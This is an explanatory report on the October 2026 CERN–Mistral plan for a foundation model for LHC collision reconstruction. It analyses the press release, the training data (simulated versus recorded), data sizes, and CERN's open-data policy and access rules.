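# The CERN–Mistral Flare partnership: data access, open science and governance

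## What CERN and Mistral announced in October 2026

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Mistral, a French AI company, want to work together to build a large AI model for analysing particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator. On 15 October 2026 they signed a statement of intent, a document that declares a plan to cooperate and usually precedes any binding contract. CERN announced it the same day in a press release, *CERN and Mistral join forces to accelerate AI for science*. Nearly everything publicly known about the plan comes from that release.

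### The partners

European governments founded CERN in 1954, and its member states still fund it. The LHC is a ring 27 kilometres around, deep underground, where two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and cross at four points. Each crossing has a large detector, run by an international group of institutes called an experiment collaboration, which also manages the detector's data. ATLAS and CMS study collisions of every kind and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. ALICE specialises in collisions between heavy nuclei, and LHCb in particles that contain a bottom quark. CERN hosts and takes part in all four collaborations, but each has its own members and rules, so an agreement with CERN is not automatically an agreement with ATLAS or CMS.

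The LHC stopped running in mid-2026 for a long upgrade. CERN expects the upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), to start around 2030 and produce ten times as many collisions.

Mistral, founded in 2023 and based in France, is best known for its language models. It releases many of them with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. In late October 2026 it released its flagship, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, with open weights.

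Mistral's physics work is newer and came largely through its purchase of Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up whose models simulate physical processes such as flows, temperatures and the deformation of materials. Johannes Brandstetter, one of Emmi's founders, took his doctorate in high-energy physics at CERN, according to Startupbusiness' *European AI hub*. He now runs AI for engineering at Mistral and speaks for the company in CERN's release. When Mistral announced the purchase, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, named aerospace, cars and semiconductors as the industrial markets he had in mind. In December 2026 Mistral introduced what it called its "first physics foundation model", which predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal crash. So when Mistral signed with CERN, it had not yet announced a physics foundation model of its own, for particle collisions or anything else.

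### The release, claim by claim

CERN wrote that it and Mistral had signed "a statement of intent to establish a long-term strategic partnership", which, read literally, means the partnership does not exist yet. But the next paragraph of the release uses the present tense, saying the partnership "brings together" CERN's knowledge of physics, data and computing with Mistral's experience in training large models, so a reader could easily think the deal was done. NEWSru.co.il was more careful than most coverage. It ended its report, *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026), by noting that the parties had signed an agreement of intent and had not presented a finished technology.

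The central promise is "a single pretrained Large Physics Model". It would be a foundation model, meaning one pretrained on a large dataset and then adapted to several tasks. It would mainly be used for reconstruction, which turns detector signals into particles and other objects that physicists can analyse.

Reconstruction is needed because a detector does not photograph a collision. It registers electrical signals in millions of sensors, and software has to work backwards from these to the particles. Today it does so in stages:

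1. Tracking algorithms join the hits in the inner layers into the curved paths of charged particles.
2. Clustering algorithms group the energy deposits in the calorimeters, the layers that stop particles and measure their energy.
3. A step called particle flow matches tracks to clusters and produces a list of probable particles.
4. Further algorithms gather those particles into jets, the sprays that a quark or gluon leaves behind, and estimate what produced each one.

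Each stage of reconstruction receives only what the previous stage passed on, so later stages can rarely recover information lost earlier. CERN noted that machine learning already helps with many of these stages. It hopes a foundation model will allow "learning across the whole reconstruction chain", with one model handling several tasks.

CERN wrote that foundation models have the potential "to build on these advances", which could mean replacing the existing software, running beside it or taking over only parts of it. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) went further than CERN, describing a model meant "to replace the specialised algorithms" now in use. The difference matters to the experiment collaborations because they would have to validate any replacement before they trusted a measurement made with it.

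The model would be trained on "billions of simulated proton-proton collisions". Simulated data are computer-generated collisions and detector signals for which the true particles are known. CERN mentions no other training data, and "billions" is the only figure in the release that describes the model. CERN does not say whether the simulations already exist, who would produce them or which detectors they would imitate.

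CERN lists four uses: reconstructing collisions, identifying particles, flagging unexpected signals and evaluating future detector designs. The first two are ordinary reconstruction. The last concerns detectors that nobody has built, so only simulation can supply the data. Flagging unexpected signals makes it harder to tell what data Mistral would see. A simulation contains only the physics its programmers put in, so to find something new, a model trained on simulations must eventually run on recorded data from real collisions. CERN does not say who would run it or where.

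In the release, CERN promised little beyond particle physics, writing only that the partnership "has the potential to contribute to" AI approaches that could serve other scientists. Reuters made a slightly stronger claim, reporting that the models themselves could later serve other sciences.

### Whether it would be the first

In the release, CERN called the planned model "the first foundation model for collider physics", which is inaccurate as written because physicists had been publishing models under that description for at least two years.

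Researchers in the field disagree about what counts as a foundation model. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) uses a deliberately broad definition with three conditions. The developers must have pretrained the model on a large amount of data, explicitly to create a representation useful for other tasks. They must then fine-tune it for a different task, or for the same task on different data. Finally, the pretrained model must do better on the new task than it would have if trained from scratch.

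CERN staff have used the term for existing work. In an April lecture, *Foundation Models for High Energy Physics*, CERN software specialist Moneta (2026) went through five examples with different training methods. One was OmniJet-α, which its developers had presented in 2024 as "the first cross-task foundation model for particle physics". *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics* (2026), whose title nearly matches CERN's phrase, appeared in June. A month before the announcement, Gonçalves (2026), in *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data*, described how such models "have so far been trained", treating them as an established class.

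A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Much of the earlier work starts late in the chain, from particles or jets that conventional software has already reconstructed. A single model that covered the whole chain, beginning with the raw hits, would be new, and the title of a November 2026 paper, *AlphaHits* (2026), still includes the phrase "towards a hit-level foundation model". CERN may have meant this narrower claim, but it wrote the broader one.

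### The two quoted statements

Enrica Porcari, CERN's Chief Information Officer, said that the partners want to "advance AI capabilities that can serve the whole physics community and be shared". This is the closest the release comes to a commitment on openness, but it is vague. "Capabilities" could mean the trained model, the code, an online service for physicists, or know-how, and "can" does not commit the partners to sharing any of them. Inside IT's *Cern und Mistral entwickeln Physik-KI* (2026), a German-language article from the Swiss trade press, also says only that the capabilities "could" be shared with physicists. NEWSru.co.il made the statement stronger, describing a system that should become a tool available to the entire scientific community.

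Brandstetter was more tentative about results. He described the work as exploring how far large AI models can help as particle physics grows more complex, and spoke of capabilities with "the potential to lead to new scientific discoveries". He said nothing about data, publication or commercial use.

### Earlier plans at CERN

The idea of a Large Physics Model was discussed at CERN well before Mistral signed an agreement, though the name has meant different things. *Large Physics Models* (2025) uses it broadly for AI systems for physics research, including language models that help with hypotheses and theory as well as data analysis. CERN's *Large Physics Models and EuCAIF* (2025), the notice for a talk held there that May, describes "ChatGPT-like tools owned and developed by the scientific community". The model in the October 2026 release is narrower, since it would process collisions rather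 than text. CERN also does not say that the scientific community would own it.

A closer match dates from September 2025, when CERN held a workshop to collect proposals for its AI research. Wuchterl (2025), in *Large Physics Model*, proposed a foundation model for reconstruction and analysis using data from CMS. It would work on three levels: single jets, whole collisions starting from clusters in the detector, and finished physics analyses. Unlike the release, the proposal came with numbers:

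| | Wuchterl's proposal, September 2025 | CERN's release, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 3 years | "long-term" |
| Staff | none available; 3 doctoral students and 2 fellows requested | not stated |
| Processors | roughly 10 to 100 high-end GPUs, for at least 6 months a year | not stated |
| Experiment | CMS | none named |
| Training data | CMS data, including unlabelled data | billions of simulated collisions |

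The plan with Mistral has the same name as this proposal and includes several of the same tasks, but CERN draws no connection between them. It is unknown whether the plan grew out of the proposal. The proposal does show that the laboratory lacked people and processors.

CERN also had limited money for AI. *Towards a CERN AI Strategy*, a 2026 slide deck by Pierini, a physicist involved in the planning, reports that CERN's AI planners had requested about 8 million Swiss francs a year for five years and hoped to get around half. The management that took over in January 2026 had given the job of coordinating AI to a new Chief Information Officer, the post Porcari holds. According to Pierini, her office was looking for outside resources and wanted to use the appeal of CERN's name to build "collaborations with major AI players". He listed the large-scale training of custom foundation models as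 one possible project, a description that closely fits the Mistral deal.

CERN's institutional reason, given in its AI strategy for 2026–2030, is that it must run the HL-LHC at unprecedented complexity and data volume while designing its successors, and it does not believe that gradually scaling up present methods will be enough.

CERN's contact with Mistral goes back at least a year. On 23 October 2025, a Mistral employee gave a 25-minute product talk in CERN's Council Chamber, *Building a sovereign system with Mistral AI* (Thomas, 2025). The notice described an overview of the company's models, open source and AI sovereignty, and nothing in it points to a joint physics model.

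### The name Flare

CERN's release does not use the name "Flare", and neither do the reports by Reuters and Inside IT. The name appears in NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, which wrote on 18 October that the project "has received the name Flare" but gave no source. The rest of its article follows CERN's release closely.

So far, CERN has confirmed only the name "Large Physics Model". The name "Flare" comes from press reports, which may have taken it from a briefing or a social-media post by one of the partners. Mistral does not appear to have published its own announcement that could confirm the name, although the release on CERN's site includes a company profile of Mistral and Reuters attributed the news to both organisations.

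### What the partners have not disclosed

The signed statement of intent does not appear to be public. CERN's release neither reproduces it nor links to it, which leaves a good deal open:

- **Budget.** CERN gives no sum and does not say which partner pays for what. Reuters pointed out the lack of a budget on the day of the announcement.
- **Timetable and milestones.** There is no start date, no date for a first version and no list of intermediate results. The one future date in the release, 2030, belongs to the HL-LHC.
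- **Computing resources.** The partners have not said how many processors they would use or whose. This bears on data access as well as cost, because training on Mistral's machines would mean sending the training data there.
- **Access terms.** CERN does not specify what data Mistral's staff could use, whether they could keep copies, or on what conditions other physicists could use the finished model.
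- **Performance measures.** Nobody has published a test that the model must pass, or said how much better than the present algorithms it would have to be.
- **The experiment collaborations.** The release does not name ALICE, ATLAS, CMS or LHCb, and so gives no hint of whether any of them has agreed to take part.

Gaps like these are normal in a statement of intent, and a later contract might fill all of them. As of early December 2026, however, neither partner seems to have published a follow-up agreement or a clarification.

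The gap over access has affected how people understood the news more than the other gaps have, because of one passage in the release. CERN wrote that it stores "around one exabyte – one million terabytes – of experimental data from the LHC", and that this scale, together with scientific precision, offers exceptional conditions for developing and testing AI. Readers who know that Mistral will train a model can easily conclude that it will train on this exabyte of data. Some of the French coverage encouraged this reading. The full headline of *Le CERN et Mistral AI s'allient pour un « Large Physics Model »* (Rochefort, 2026) adds "trained on the LHC's collisions" but leaves out that the collisions are simulated. *Des milliards de simulations de collision* (Lausson, 2026) includes the simulations in its headline, but the text that accompanied the article on social media mentioned a million terabytes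 of LHC data and a single AI model to process them.

CERN mentioned the exabyte of data and the model on the same page, but did not say that Mistral would receive any of that data. This leaves open what data Mistral would get and who would have to agree.

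## Simulated and recorded collisions: which data the model would use

CERN named only simulated collisions as training data. Mistral might also receive information from the detectors, depending on who makes the simulations and whether physicists later adjust the model with recorded data.

### Making a simulated collision

Elitez, Gessinger and colleagues (2025), in *ColliderML*, published a simulated dataset for training AI models. Five of the eight authors work at CERN, and they followed the same four steps as the LHC experiments:

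1. An event generator works out from theory which particles could emerge when two protons collide, and picks one outcome at random, weighted by how likely it is. It then follows the quarks and gluons as they radiate and turn into ordinary particles.
2. A detector simulation, usually a program called Geant4, moves each particle through a computer model of the detector. At every step it works out whether the particle scatters, loses energy, decays or creates new particles.
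3. Digitisation converts the energy left in each sensor into the signal that the electronics would have produced. Elitez and colleagues divided the silicon sensors into small segments, added random noise and dropped signals below a threshold.
4. The reconstruction software then runs on those signals.

An event is everything that a detector registers in one crossing of the beams. At the HL-LHC, about 200 pairs of protons will collide in each crossing. Usually only one of those collisions is interesting, and the rest, called pile-up, obscure it. Elitez and colleagues therefore mixed around 200 pile-up collisions into each event before simulating the detector.

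### Recording a real one

*Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) reports that protons collide inside ATLAS about two billion times a second, in roughly 30 million beam crossings. No computer system could store all this data, so a filter called the trigger selects which events to keep. *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023) describes two levels of selection, first by custom electronics within 2.5 microseconds and then by software running on commercial computers. The trigger keeps about 3,500 complete events a second, or one crossing in every 8,600.

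Reconstruction software takes the raw data that survives, applies the detector's calibration and alignment, identifies the particles and writes them to a smaller file. According to *The ATLAS EventIndex* (2022), this file is distributed to ATLAS members over a worldwide computing grid.

ATLAS uses the same software to reconstruct collisions from simulated and recorded signals. CERN wants the Large Physics Model to learn this reconstruction step, so in principle a model could train on simulated signals and then run on recorded ones.

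Physicists know which particles produced each signal in a simulated collision, but not in a recorded one. In the dataset by Elitez and colleagues, every tracker hit carries the number of the particle that caused it, and every calorimeter cell has a list of the particles that left energy there. Supervised training compares the model's predictions with these labels and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. For recorded collisions, physicists could use the output of today's algorithms as labels, but the model would then learn to reproduce those algorithms' mistakes. So CERN had a good technical reason to choose simulation, whatever it thinks about sharing recorded data.

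### Whose simulations

CERN did not specify whose simulations it meant, and EconoTimes' *CERN and Mistral AI Agree to Develop a Model for Collider Research* (2026) noted that the partners had not explained how they would select or prepare the simulations.

The experiment collaborations already have large numbers of simulated collisions. ATLAS recorded about 18 billion complete events between 2015 and 2018, and it generally simulates two to three times as many events as it records, which would make 36 to 54 billion simulated events for those years alone. These official samples imitate one detector under the conditions of a particular period. ATLAS validates them before its physicists use them, and stores them, along with its recorded data, at computing centres around the world.

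Some simulations are public, but most leave out the detector signals that a model of the whole chain would need. ATLAS has released two billion simulated events in a format that contains reconstructed particles and jets, so a model trained on them would start roughly where reconstruction ends. ATLAS has also published the output of its event generators in around 80 records, which *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) describes. Those files don't include the detector simulation, so anyone who wanted detector signals would have to run the remaining steps themselves.

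The third option is to make new simulations, as Elitez and colleagues did. They used the OpenDataDetector, a fictional detector whose tracker resembles the one planned for ATLAS and one of whose calorimeters resembles a CMS design. Simulating the detector took the most computing time of any step. They made it about four times faster, but still had enough computing time for only a little over a million events.

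Fast simulation takes less computing because it replaces the step-by-step journey through the detector with simple formulas, for example by drawing a slightly blurred curve for a charged particle's path. It can supply billions of examples, but reconstruction begins with energy deposits in the tracker and calorimeters, and Elitez and colleagues point out that Delphes, a popular fast simulation program, cannot produce realistic ones.

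The likely source of the data depends on whether CERN's "billions of simulated proton-proton collisions" refers to events or individual collisions. If it means events, the partners would need at least a thousand times as many as Elitez and colleagues produced, and the experiments' official samples would be the obvious source. But each HL-LHC event contains about 200 proton-proton collisions. If CERN is counting those, the existing dataset already holds about 200 million, and one ten times its size would hold two billion. CERN could produce that larger dataset without using any files from ATLAS or CMS.

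Official samples also have drawbacks for training. To save computing time, the experiments usually simulate a pool of pile-up collisions and reuse them, so the same hits can appear tens or hundreds of times in a dataset. Elitez and colleagues worried that a large model might memorise these hits, so they generated every pile-up collision afresh. They also found that the standard settings of their simulation toolkit discarded most of the particles and assigned their hits to a few ancestors. If an experiment's samples omit particles in the same way, they lack some of the labels that a model starting from hits would need.

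The choice of sample also determines what Mistral would learn about a real detector:

| Sample | Contains detector signals? | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An experiment's official simulation, with signals | yes | the detector's layout, response, noise and calibration in detail |
| ATLAS's public simulation | no, only reconstructed objects | nothing that is not already public |
| ATLAS's public generator output | no | nothing about the detector |
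| New simulation of an invented detector | yes | nothing specific to any experiment |
| New simulation of a real detector | yes | about as much as an official sample |

Even the official simulated samples would reveal fewer secrets than one might expect. ATLAS publishes its software under an open-source licence, and *The First Release of ATLAS Open Data for Research* (Marshall, 2024) showed that anyone can explore the detector's geometry in a web browser. Knowing how to do an analysis is harder to acquire. Marshall said in the talk that analysis code is almost never public and that working out the systematic uncertainties is the hardest part of an analysis. Because simulated samples contain no real collisions, nobody could use them to make a discovery before the experiments do.

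### How much data that is

If the model trained on two billion simulated events of 1 megabyte each, it would use 2 petabytes of data, or 0.2% of an exabyte. The 1 megabyte is a guess, and event sizes vary a lot with the format. ATLAS's two current analysis formats have targets of 50 and 10 kilobytes per event, according to *A flexible and efficient approach for missing transverse momentum reconstruction* (2023). Fuller reconstruction output, which kept enough detail to make the raw data unnecessary for most purposes, took about 700 kilobytes per event, according to *Persistent Data Layout and Infrastructure for Efficient Selective Retrieval of Event Data* (2011). A raw event with 60 collisions per crossing takes 2.1 megabytes.

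| Format | Size per event | Two billion events | Compared with one exabyte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed size | 1 MB | 2 PB | 0.2% |
| Compact analysis format | 10 kB | 20 TB | 0.002% |
| Larger analysis format | 50 kB | 100 TB | 0.01% |
| Full reconstruction output, 2011 | 700 kB | 1.4 PB | 0.14% |
| Raw data | 2.1 MB | 4.2 PB | 0.42% |

ATLAS's public release contains two billion simulated events in the compact format. Marshall gave their total size as 20 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

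A model of the whole chain would need something closer to the last row, plus space for the stored answers. HL-LHC events would be larger still. If event size grew in proportion to pile-up, an event with 200 collisions would take about 7 megabytes, and two billion of them would take 14 petabytes, or 1.4% of an exabyte. The partners could use more than two billion events, but nothing CERN has announced requires anything near an exabyte.

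These percentages only compare sizes, since the exabyte may not include any simulated data. Harris's *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC* describes it as data "gathered from the Large Hadron Collider" that remain after filtering by the trigger, which sounds like recorded data. ATLAS alone took about 50 petabytes of raw data a year in the LHC's latest run, so four experiments could have filled most of an exabyte over fifteen years without any simulation. But CERN gives no breakdown, and the total may well include processed copies.

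A second exabyte figure for CERN is easy to confuse with the first. Smith's *An exabyte of disk storage at CERN* reported that the laboratory's disks could hold a million terabytes. That is the total capacity shared by every experiment and service at CERN, whereas the LHC archive is mostly on magnetic tape. In *Q&A*, Blumenfeld's interview for a company that sells tape libraries to CERN, Vladimir Bahyl, who looks after the tapes, said "We don't own the data" and that CERN keeps one copy while partner institutes keep another.

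### Where simulation goes wrong

A model trained on simulation can learn the simulation's errors along with the physics. Theorists cannot calculate exactly how quarks and gluons turn into ordinary particles, so event generators use approximations that differ from one generator to another. A real detector also has sensors that are slightly out of place, noisy channels and calibrations that drift. If the model relies on details that are wrong in the simulation, it can score very well on simulated collisions but worse on real ones.

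In his April lecture, Moneta gave the example of RS3L, a jet model whose developers simulated the same collisions several times. The model's output for the same collision shifted a little when they changed only the random numbers, and more when they used a different program to simulate how quarks and gluons radiate, or changed that program's settings.

Physicists can measure and correct the mismatch in several ways. They can study a well-understood process, such as a Z boson decaying into two electrons or two muons. Because they know the Z boson's mass very precisely, they can compare how the reconstruction performs on recorded and simulated decays, and derive a correction and an uncertainty from the difference. They can also train a classifier to tell recorded events from simulated ones, then give more weight to the simulated events that look most like real data. Finally, they can repeat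 an analysis with altered simulations to see how much the result changes. ATLAS included altered samples in its public release for this purpose.

More simulation would not remove the problem. Physicists already train at the scale CERN has in mind: Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, reported that a model called OmniLearned had trained on over one billion jets. Moneta showed a study of models that identify which kind of quark produced a jet, with up to 3 billion parameters and 7.7 billion training jets. Their error followed a simple formula:

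L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training jets, and L∞ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Adding jets shrinks the last term. But to calculate the error, the researchers needed to know what each jet really was, and they can know that only for simulated jets. So the formula predicts how well a model will do on more simulated jets, but doesn't account for any mismatch between simulated and real ones.

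The results that physicists discussed in 2025 and 2026 are encouraging, but none of them quite tests what CERN plans:

- The developers of OmniLearn, the predecessor of OmniLearned, pretrained it on 100 million jets from fast simulation and then adapted it to ATLAS's detailed simulation. With 4 million ATLAS jets it classified 89.4% correctly, as many as the best earlier model had managed with ten times the data. The same network without pretraining reached 89.0%, so the gain was small, and both datasets were simulated.
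- Another team pretrained a model on one dataset without using its labels, as if it were recorded data. They then fine-tuned it on a second, labelled dataset and tested it on the first. It did about equally well on both. But the "recorded" data in this test were a stand-in.
- OmniJet-α's developers used genuine recorded data, pretraining on 180 million jets from CMS's public files. This helped when the model later learned to generate simulated jets, especially for a feature of their inner structure that is hard to simulate. With very little fine-tuning data, a model without pretraining sometimes scored better.
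- In September 2026 Gonçalves presented what he believed was the first particle-level foundation model pretrained directly on recorded heavy-ion collisions, also from public files.

A direct test would be to train a model on simulated hits and measure how well it reconstructs recorded ones. Elitez and colleagues plan a partial substitute, a set of 300,000 events with deliberate miscalibrations, so that developers can test how well a model works when the detector differs from the one it was trained on. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* concluded in 2025 that nobody yet knew whether choosing simulation over usable recorded data for pretraining makes a model worse.

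### Using recorded data without giving it to Mistral

Recorded data could enter at either end of the training, and this affects who would need to hold them.

Some physicists want to pretrain the model on recorded data. It would learn from unlabelled collisions, for instance by predicting parts that its developers had hidden, and they would use simulation only for fine-tuning. Moneta called this the scenario "we want for foundation models in experiments". Wuchterl proposed it for jets in CMS, hoping the model would not inherit the simulation's bias. Pretraining needs the most data and processors, so if Mistral did it on its own machines, a large amount of recorded data would have to go there.

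CERN and Mistral have announced the opposite order, with simulation first. Recorded data would come in at the end, when an experiment checks, corrects and perhaps fine-tunes the model. That last stage takes far less computing than training the model, and an experiment could do it on its own computers if Mistral handed over the trained parameters. Wuchterl's proposal already included a tuning procedure that "could run on a local cluster".

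A related result suggests that the adaptation could need much less data and training than starting from scratch. CaloDiT-2, a model developed at CERN, generates simulated particle showers in calorimeters. Its developers pretrained it on four detector designs and then adapted it to a fifth. With 1,000 new examples and 5,000 training steps, it matched a model trained from scratch on 25,000 examples for 50,000 steps. Generating showers is a different task from reconstruction, and a real detector has flaws that a simulated design lacks, so these reductions might not carry over.

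The training method could also limit what the experiments can do, because a model that always needs correct answers for training cannot learn directly from recorded collisions. Physicists can still correct its output afterwards. CERN has not said which method the partnership would use.

The experiments might still end up sending recorded data to Mistral. If Mistral kept the parameters and offered the model only as an online service, the experiments would have to send detector signals to its computers to use it. And if fine-tuning was not enough, the partners might want to repeat the expensive pretraining with recorded data included. Moneta listed access to "full experimental data" among the things a Large Physics Model needs. He also suggested that disputes over ownership might be avoided through federated learning, in which each data holder trains a copy of the model locally and sends back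 only the changes to its parameters.

### Does Mistral get access to CERN's data?

The claim that Mistral is gaining access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets resembles a sentence in the release, where CERN called itself "home to one of the world's largest volumes of scientific data". That sentence describes CERN's archive, and EconoTimes reported that the planned training data are separate from it.

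If the claim means the exabyte of recorded data, nothing published supports it, and the training that CERN describes does not need that data.

The announcement fits well with a weaker claim, that Mistral gets to work with a very large set of simulated collisions. That set might be one of the largest in science if it came from the experiments' official samples, but it could be much smaller if CERN generated it for the project.

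Anyone, including Mistral, can also use some recorded data without a partnership. CERN's *ATLAS releases 65 TB of open data for research* announced over 7 billion recorded events, free for any use, and all four large experiments have now released substantial research-quality datasets, according to *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2026). The recorded part of the ATLAS release is 45 terabytes, less than 0.005% of an exabyte, and contains reconstructed particles rather than raw signals. To use data beyond the public files, Mistral would need an arrangement that neither partner has announced.

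## What CERN publishes for everyone, and what needs permission

In 2020, CERN and the experiments agreed on common rules for releasing LHC data publicly. A working group of CERN managers, experiment members and data specialists wrote the rules, and CERN (2020) published them that December as the *CERN Open Data Policy for the LHC Experiments*. The collaboration boards of ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, on which each experiment's institutes have seats, all endorsed the policy. It covers only public releases and has no rules on sharing unreleased data privately with companies or anyone else.

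### The four levels of data

| Level | Contents | What the experiments agreed to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Published results and supporting numbers | Everything, at the time of publication |
| 2 | Simplified data for teaching | Selected samples, on each experiment's own schedule |
| 3 | Reconstructed data good enough for research | Growing portions after a delay, and all of it when the collaboration closes |
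| 4 | Raw detector data | Small samples at most, if an experiment chooses |

Besides papers, experiments may publish likelihoods at Level 1, which are formulas for how probable the observed result would be under different theories. A theorist can use them to test a new idea without the collision data. Level 2 files are small and simple, and the working group considered them inadequate for scientific publications. They are popular in schools, and McCauley (2026) reported in *Open data from the CMS experiment at the LHC* that tens of thousands of students had used the CMS files.

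Level 3 matters most for AI. The working group wanted these files to be detailed enough for "algorithmic, performance and physics studies", so training a model on them is well within the intended uses. Each release should come with software, documentation, worked examples and "appropriate simulated data samples". The working group did not define "appropriate", so each experiment decides which simulations to publish and how many.

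### When the five years begin

CERN has described the start of the policy's five-year delay in two ways. In its announcement, CERN (2020) wrote that releases would begin "approximately five years after collection". Under the policy itself, the experiments aim to begin releasing data "within five years of the conclusion of the run period". A run is several years of LHC operation between long shutdowns, so the two dates can be years apart.

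Run 2, for example, lasted from 2015 to 2018. Based on the announcement, data from the 2015 collisions should have started to appear in 2020, but the policy gave the experiments until the end of 2023. ATLAS released its 2015 and 2016 proton collision data in July 2024, a few months after the later date. Run 3 began in 2022 and ended in mid-2026, so its first releases are due by about mid-2031 under the policy.

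Releases only start on that date. An experiment may withhold data that its members are still analysing, and it need not release everything until the collaboration closes, which could be decades away because the HL-LHC is still to come.

CMS also has a timetable of its own, which runs from the year in which it took the data. CMS (2020) set it out in its data preservation and open access policy:

- CMS will normally release half of its data six years after taking them, and the rest within ten years or when the main analysis work has ended.
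- While CMS still plans to take similar data, it will release no more than 20% of the data with that collision type and a similar energy.
- The Collaboration Board can release particular datasets earlier or later "in exceptional circumstances".

The first rule would make half of the 2022 collision data public in 2028. The second rule could prevent that, because the HL-LHC will collide protons at about the same energy as Run 3. ATLAS has a 20% limit too. Marshall (2026) noted in *ATLAS Open Data (and AI)* that this limit "might cap our output in the 2030s".

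### What CC0 allows

The experiments release their data under CC0, a Creative Commons waiver that lets anyone reuse material for any purpose. A company can copy the files, train a model on them and sell the result without asking or paying anyone.

The working group wrote that users "must" cite the data, acknowledge the experiment and make their papers clearly distinguishable from the collaboration's own. But CC0 gives up the copyright that an experiment would normally use to enforce such conditions. CMS only "expected" users to cite its data, and Marshall described a "request for citation". In practice, citation is a scientific custom that a company could ignore with some damage to its reputation.

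CERN (2020) also states, on the portal page for the policy, that neither it nor the experiments endorse any work that people produce with the data. If Mistral trained a model on public CMS collision data, it could truthfully say so, but that would not mean CMS had approved the model.

Members of an experiment can have less freedom to use its public data than outsiders do. The policy lets each collaboration restrict its own members, and McCauley mentioned that CMS does so, but ATLAS lets its members publish papers based on its open data. If Mistral's staff joined CMS to see unreleased collision data, they might have to accept limits on public data they could otherwise use freely.

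### Why raw data stay closed

The working group gave practical reasons for not releasing the full raw data. Outsiders would need to understand the detector and its software in great detail and have enormous computing resources. The files are also stored in archives that are hard to read in bulk. Even physicists inside a collaboration don't have general direct access to the raw data. The collaboration processes the data centrally, and its members work with the reconstructed output.

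CERN (2023) put it more bluntly in slides for a talk on the policy: "Not useful, will not be released." The policy itself is slightly less strict. An experiment may publish representative samples of raw data alongside a level 3 release, and the working group named machine learning as a reason to do so. CMS has already used this option. Marshall reported that it had recently released some raw data for the CICADA project with hardly any public documentation, while CMS members could consult the internal documentation. He was unsure whether ATLAS would accept this arrangement.

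These reasons are weaker for Mistral than for most outsiders, because it has experience with large-scale computing and could ask CERN experts for help through a partnership. If the partners wanted to train on raw collision data, getting an experiment to agree would probably be the harder problem.

They might well want to, since public files leave out most of what a reconstruction model would start from. Bellis and McCauley (2026), in *CMS Open Data*, listed the approximate size of a CMS event in each format:

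| CMS format | Size per event | Public availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reconstruction output | 3,000 kB | not one of the standard public formats |
| AOD | 500 kB | Run 1 only |
| MiniAOD | 50 kB | Run 2 |
| NanoAOD | 2 kB | Run 2 |

A Run 2 event takes up less than 2% as much space in MiniAOD as in the full reconstruction output. CMS made it smaller by keeping only what physicists need for measurements, mainly the reconstructed particles.

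### What is public now

The experiments publish data through the CERN Open Data Portal. In May 2026 the portal held more than 5 petabytes, in 80,000 records and 3 million files from eight experiments (Saiz, 2026, *CERN Open Data Portal*). That is about 0.5% of the exabyte that CERN stores. About a petabyte of the portal's data is simulated output from ATLAS's event generators rather than recorded data.

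Many of the big releases came in 2023 and 2024, the years that CERN (2025) reviewed in its first Open Science Report. According to a working draft of the review by CERN staff, LHCb finished releasing its Run 1 proton data in December 2023, CMS published a large batch of Run 2 data in April 2024, and ATLAS followed with proton data in July and its first heavy-ion data in December.

| Experiment | Recorded data available for research | Total size, with simulation | Latest release of recorded data |
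| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMS | over 16 billion events, from 2010–2013, 2015 and 2016 | over 4 PB | April 2024 |
| ATLAS | over 7 billion proton events from 2015–2016, and 221 million lead events | about 1 PB | December 2024 |
| LHCb | Run 1 in full; Run 2 on request | over 4 PB | February 2026 |
| ALICE | one dataset from 2015 | not stated | March 2026 |

CMS has shared the most. It has published recorded data and more than 50,000 simulated datasets, and in April 2026 it was preparing to release its 2017 collision data.

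The figures for CMS, ATLAS and LHCb add up to about 9 petabytes, far more than the 5 advertised on the portal, probably because most of LHCb's data are not there. In February, LHCb (2026) launched a service that lets the public request files made from its Run 1 and, for the first time, Run 2 collisions. Users specify the particles and quantities they want and check the result of a test. According to LHCb's slides, its open data team then merges the request, and the full job runs on the computing grid. This saves storage, and users don't have to learn LHCb's software. But the service is a poor fit for training a large model, because users get a custom extract, and only after the LHCb team has processed their request.

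ALICE has been the slowest to release data. CERN's working draft from early 2025 still left ALICE's status blank. The dataset that ALICE (2026) released in March contains reconstructed collisions, though the announcement calls it "educational".

A lack of money and staff limits releases more than secrecy does. CERN's IT department had agreed to store the open data only until the end of 2025, and the working draft listed storage after that date as an open question. The portal began moving data to tape in October 2025, and Bellis and McCauley warned that retrieving files could then take days or weeks. Marshall estimated that ATLAS releases roughly 10% of what it has. He attributed the limit almost entirely to a lack of people to do the work, and said nobody in the collaboration had yet resisted the principle of releasing more when a request was well justified.

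### What physicists have done with public data

Researchers outside an experiment have used its public data for searches for new particles, studies of jets and, increasingly, AI. In *Searching For Anomalies with Foundation Models*, Nachman and Mikuni (2026) used the OmniLearned model to carry out a complete search on public CMS collisions that produced two jets. Such a search depends on estimating the background, meaning the number of ordinary collisions that would look like the signal. Their estimate worked well in the regions they used for checking. In the region where a new particle might have appeared, they saw a significant excess of events but could not model the background accurately, so the excess is poor evidence of anything new.

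The working group had anticipated this kind of difficulty, warning outside authors that they would lack the "tacit knowledge" the collaborations had built up over decades. CMS's own physicists might have modelled the background better or run into the same problem.

Several groups have used the data to train or test foundation models. Gonçalves presented one in September 2026 that was built without special access. He and two colleagues, one of them partly based at CERN, used 75.5 million lead-lead collisions that CMS recorded in 2010. They represented each collision as a list of reconstructed particles, hid some of the particles' properties and trained the model to fill them in.

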